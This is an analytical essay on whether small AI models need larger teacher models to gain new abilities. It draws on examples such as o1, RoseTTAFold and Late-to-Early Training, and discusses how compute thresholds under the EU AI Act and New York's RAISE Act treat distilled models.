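OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model released to the public, so it had no earlier public reasoning model to learn from. It may not have been especially large either. In its rough estimate of o1's training compute, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o, which Erdil guesses was about a ninth of the size of GPT-4. If both are right, one of the most important new abilities of recent years first appeared in a model much smaller than OpenAI's largest. Someone who thinks small models depend on larger ones could reply that GPT-4o had probably learned from GPT-4, though nobody outside OpenAI can check.

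Reinforcement learning can work without a teacher because a mathematics answer or a computer program can often be checked automatically. DeepSeek's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained for mathematics are an example at small scale. Better training choices can also help by themselves, as Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text did. Kim and colleagues got large gains from teachers no bigger than the student.

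A company with little compute can also invent new methods. Epoch AI's essay cites two from DeepSeek, a more efficient form of attention (the operation by which a transformer relates words to one another) and a simpler method of reinforcement learning. Having little compute might even encourage invention, since trying a risky idea wastes less money when the training run is small. But testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and many of the best-known advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Small models may therefore depend on large companies' research even when they don't learn from those companies' models.

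People can learn that something is possible without learning exactly how it was done. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was far ahead of other systems when DeepMind revealed its results. A small academic team knew its general design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Within about seven months, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. By Epoch AI's estimates, RoseTTAFold took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train, roughly half as much as AlphaFold 2.

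Other developers also released reasoning models within months of o1, some trained with several times less compute. This is a weaker example than RoseTTAFold, because OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. RoseTTAFold's developers needed AlphaFold 2's success and some hints about how it was done, but not its outputs. Halting frontier training would remove this kind of help too, so progress in small models might slow even if distillation had never mattered much.

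### Small models that help train large ones

Small models sometimes come first and help train large ones. In *Late-to-Early Training*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) used existing small models to speed up the pretraining of models up to ten times their size.

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers for the next one. The researchers ran the same text through both models. They then trained an early layer of the large model to produce numbers resembling those from the last layer of the small one. The large model could thus get near the start of its stack what the small model had worked out by the end, and use its remaining layers to improve on it. At training step $s$, the quantity to minimise was

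$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \lambda_0\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{s}{S}\right)\cos(h_{\text{large}}, h_{\text{small}})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss, $h_{\text{large}}$ and $h_{\text{small}}$ are the two lists of numbers, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The constant $\lambda_0$ sets the initial weight on their resemblance. That weight falls to zero by step $S$, so the small model no longer constrains the large one after that.

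The table gives average accuracy on nine tests after training on about 20 billion tokens.

| Training method | 1.4 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| Distillation from a smaller model | 41.4% | 42.2% |
| New method, 67% of the steps | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| New method, all the steps | 43.6% | 45.5% |

With the new method, both models surpassed ordinary training after two thirds of the steps, and Zhao and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 1.6 times for the smaller one. Running a helper a tenth of the model's size adds only about 3% to the compute of each step. Training the models to imitate the helper's probabilities instead left both slightly worse than ordinary training did.

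More than half of the 1.4-billion-parameter model's gain came from one yes-or-no test, BoolQ, on which the ordinarily trained version scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The larger model's result is more convincing because it improved on all nine tests. But 20 billion tokens is only about 3 per parameter for a model of that size. A head start matters most when training is short, so the advantage could be much smaller after trillions of tokens.

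In Bao and colleagues' reasoning experiments, small expert models also improved much larger students. Neither study shows a small model reaching a new ability before any large one. But both show that small models can improve larger ones, so a developer could use a small model to train a large one more cheaply and then use the large one to teach the next small one.

### Why released models can't settle it

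Large models would tend to reach new abilities first even if no model ever learned from another. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain that better hardware and methods make existing abilities cheaper to achieve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The same improvements let every developer do more with its budget, so the developer with the biggest budget tends to find each new ability first, and others reach it later as costs fall.

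In the basic version of their model, everybody trains from scratch. We'd therefore expect large models to lead and small ones to follow even if the small models didn't depend on the large ones, so a long record of this pattern isn't evidence of dependence.

Developers also rarely publish enough to trace where a model's abilities came from. VibeThinker's developers don't name its teachers. Some analysts try to infer which models a model learned from by looking at the words and phrases it overuses. Epoch AI's essay mentions one such analysis, in which DeepSeek appears to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. It also mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's, but reaches no firm conclusion about either. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building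 products on Chinese open models, so borrowing happens in both directions. And a developer who never queries a larger model may still train on its text, because people post so much of it on the web.

A researcher could learn more by training the same small model twice with the same compute, once without a larger model's help and once with it. The first copy would train on human text written before large language models were common, then go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The second would train the same way, except that text from a larger model would replace some of the human text. The researcher would have to tune both copies equally well and keep larger models out of the first copy's training entirely, including the software that filters its text and grades its answers. A third copy, taught by a model of its own size, would show how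 much of any benefit came from the teacher being large.

A single difference in scores wouldn't show that the teacher was necessary, so the researcher should keep giving the untaught copy more compute and text. If it catches up after using four times as much compute, the teacher saved compute but wasn't necessary. If it levels off below the taught copy however long it trains, that would be good evidence for the strong form of dependence, at least for that ability and that size of model.

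DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter models are among the closest public comparisons, but they were trained with different amounts of compute and on different text. Even in a perfect comparison, the researcher would already know from large models that the ability was achievable and roughly how to train for it. The experiment also couldn't show whether a small model would ever have developed the ability first, because the teacher must have it before the experiment starts.

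### How abilities would spread

Epoch AI's estimate can be added to the earlier forecast of how long a follower with less compute has to wait. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of $r$ each year, a teacher that saves a factor of $s$ shortens the wait by $\log s / \log r$ years, as long as the follower's compute gap is larger than $s$. With methods improving threefold a year, a fourfold saving removes about 1.3 years. The wait falls from 2.1 years to 0.8 for a tenfold gap and from 6.3 to 5.0 for a thousandfold gap, so the teacher removes most of the wait for a well-funded rival but only a fifth of it for a hobbyist. (The faster catch-up rates would be wrong here, because they already include gains from teachers.)

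If frontier training stopped, followers could still get this saving on every ability that existing models have, but not on new abilities. On the milder view of dependence, a halt would slow small models' progress but not stop it, and after enough years they could pass the last frontier models. On the strong view, they would level off somewhere below those models.

If the strong view is right and a large model has to come first, abilities would be easier to contain. Frontier companies could delay the spread of an ability by keeping their best models private, and any dangerous ability would appear first in a handful of companies that governments can watch. If small models can develop the same abilities independently, withholding large models causes less delay, and even with a ban on very large training runs, the next dangerous ability could emerge from a smaller run that nobody was monitoring.

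Pilz and colleagues recommend overseeing the largest developers, because most dangerous abilities will probably appear in their models first, and building defences before others catch up. Their argument requires only that the developers with the biggest budgets stay ahead, not that small models depend on large ones. They also allow for exceptions, since a specialised biological model might be dangerous without being large. An early version of AlphaFold took only about $10^{20}$ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

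Distillation shortens the interval they want to use. They treat internet access to a leader's model as something the developer can monitor and restrict. But once a rival has trained on the model's answers, the developer no longer controls how people use the copied ability. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards.

### Should the teacher's compute count?

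Many rules for advanced AI apply above a fixed amount of training compute, so someone has to decide whether a student model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher. Researchers usually leave some of the teacher's compute out. For example, *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16 to 37 GPU hours for training students by three methods, which excludes the reinforcement learning used to prepare the teacher. That figure is fine for comparing ways to train a student, but it understates the compute behind the student's abilities.

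Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission wants developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities. This includes compute used to generate training text that isn't public, even text the developer discards. But developers need not count the compute used to train a teacher model.

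A hypothetical teacher model took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters per token. It generates 1 trillion tokens of private text for a student model with 30 billion parameters, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in all.

| What counts | Total for the student | Above $10^{25}$? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | No |
| Also the teacher's writing | $3.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | No |
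| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Yes |
| Also all of the teacher's training | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | Yes |

The guidelines give the total in the second row. Even if the developer discarded 90% of the teacher's output, the total would be only $6.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The omission could matter more as compute budgets grow. Busbridge and colleagues found that, for a student of fixed size, the best way to use a larger budget is to choose a bigger teacher and put a larger share of the compute into running it.

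The guidelines also make a slightly odd distinction. If a developer starts the student from another model's parameters, the compute used to train those parameters does count. Mistral's method of cutting down a larger model and then distilling into the result would therefore include the larger model's compute in the student's total. That compute would be left out if the student started from random parameters and learned from the same teacher, even if it ended up equally capable.

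*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal commentary, says that a distilled model's compute total has to include the original model's compute, which conflicts with the Commission's list of exclusions. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold.

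New York tried a more direct approach and then dropped it. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of these if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause. Even a strong student is now a frontier model under that law only if it passes the compute threshold itself.

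Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would be a bad fix, because it would put a tiny model that had learned from a frontier teacher only how to sort emails in the same class as the teacher. Splitting the teacher's compute among its students isn't much better, because each student's share would shrink whenever the developer trained another one. With a hundred students instead of ten, the model in the table would drop back below the threshold without having changed. Also, a developer whose student learned from somebody else's closed model usually can't know how much compute that model took.

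New York's original clause avoided most of these problems. It treated a frontier teacher as a reason to examine a student and used the $5 million minimum to exclude trivial ones. That minimum would need to fall as training gets cheaper, and regulators would still need developers to disclose their teachers. But whether a student is dangerous depends on what it can do, so having a frontier teacher should trigger a requirement to test the student's abilities, however much compute its own training used.
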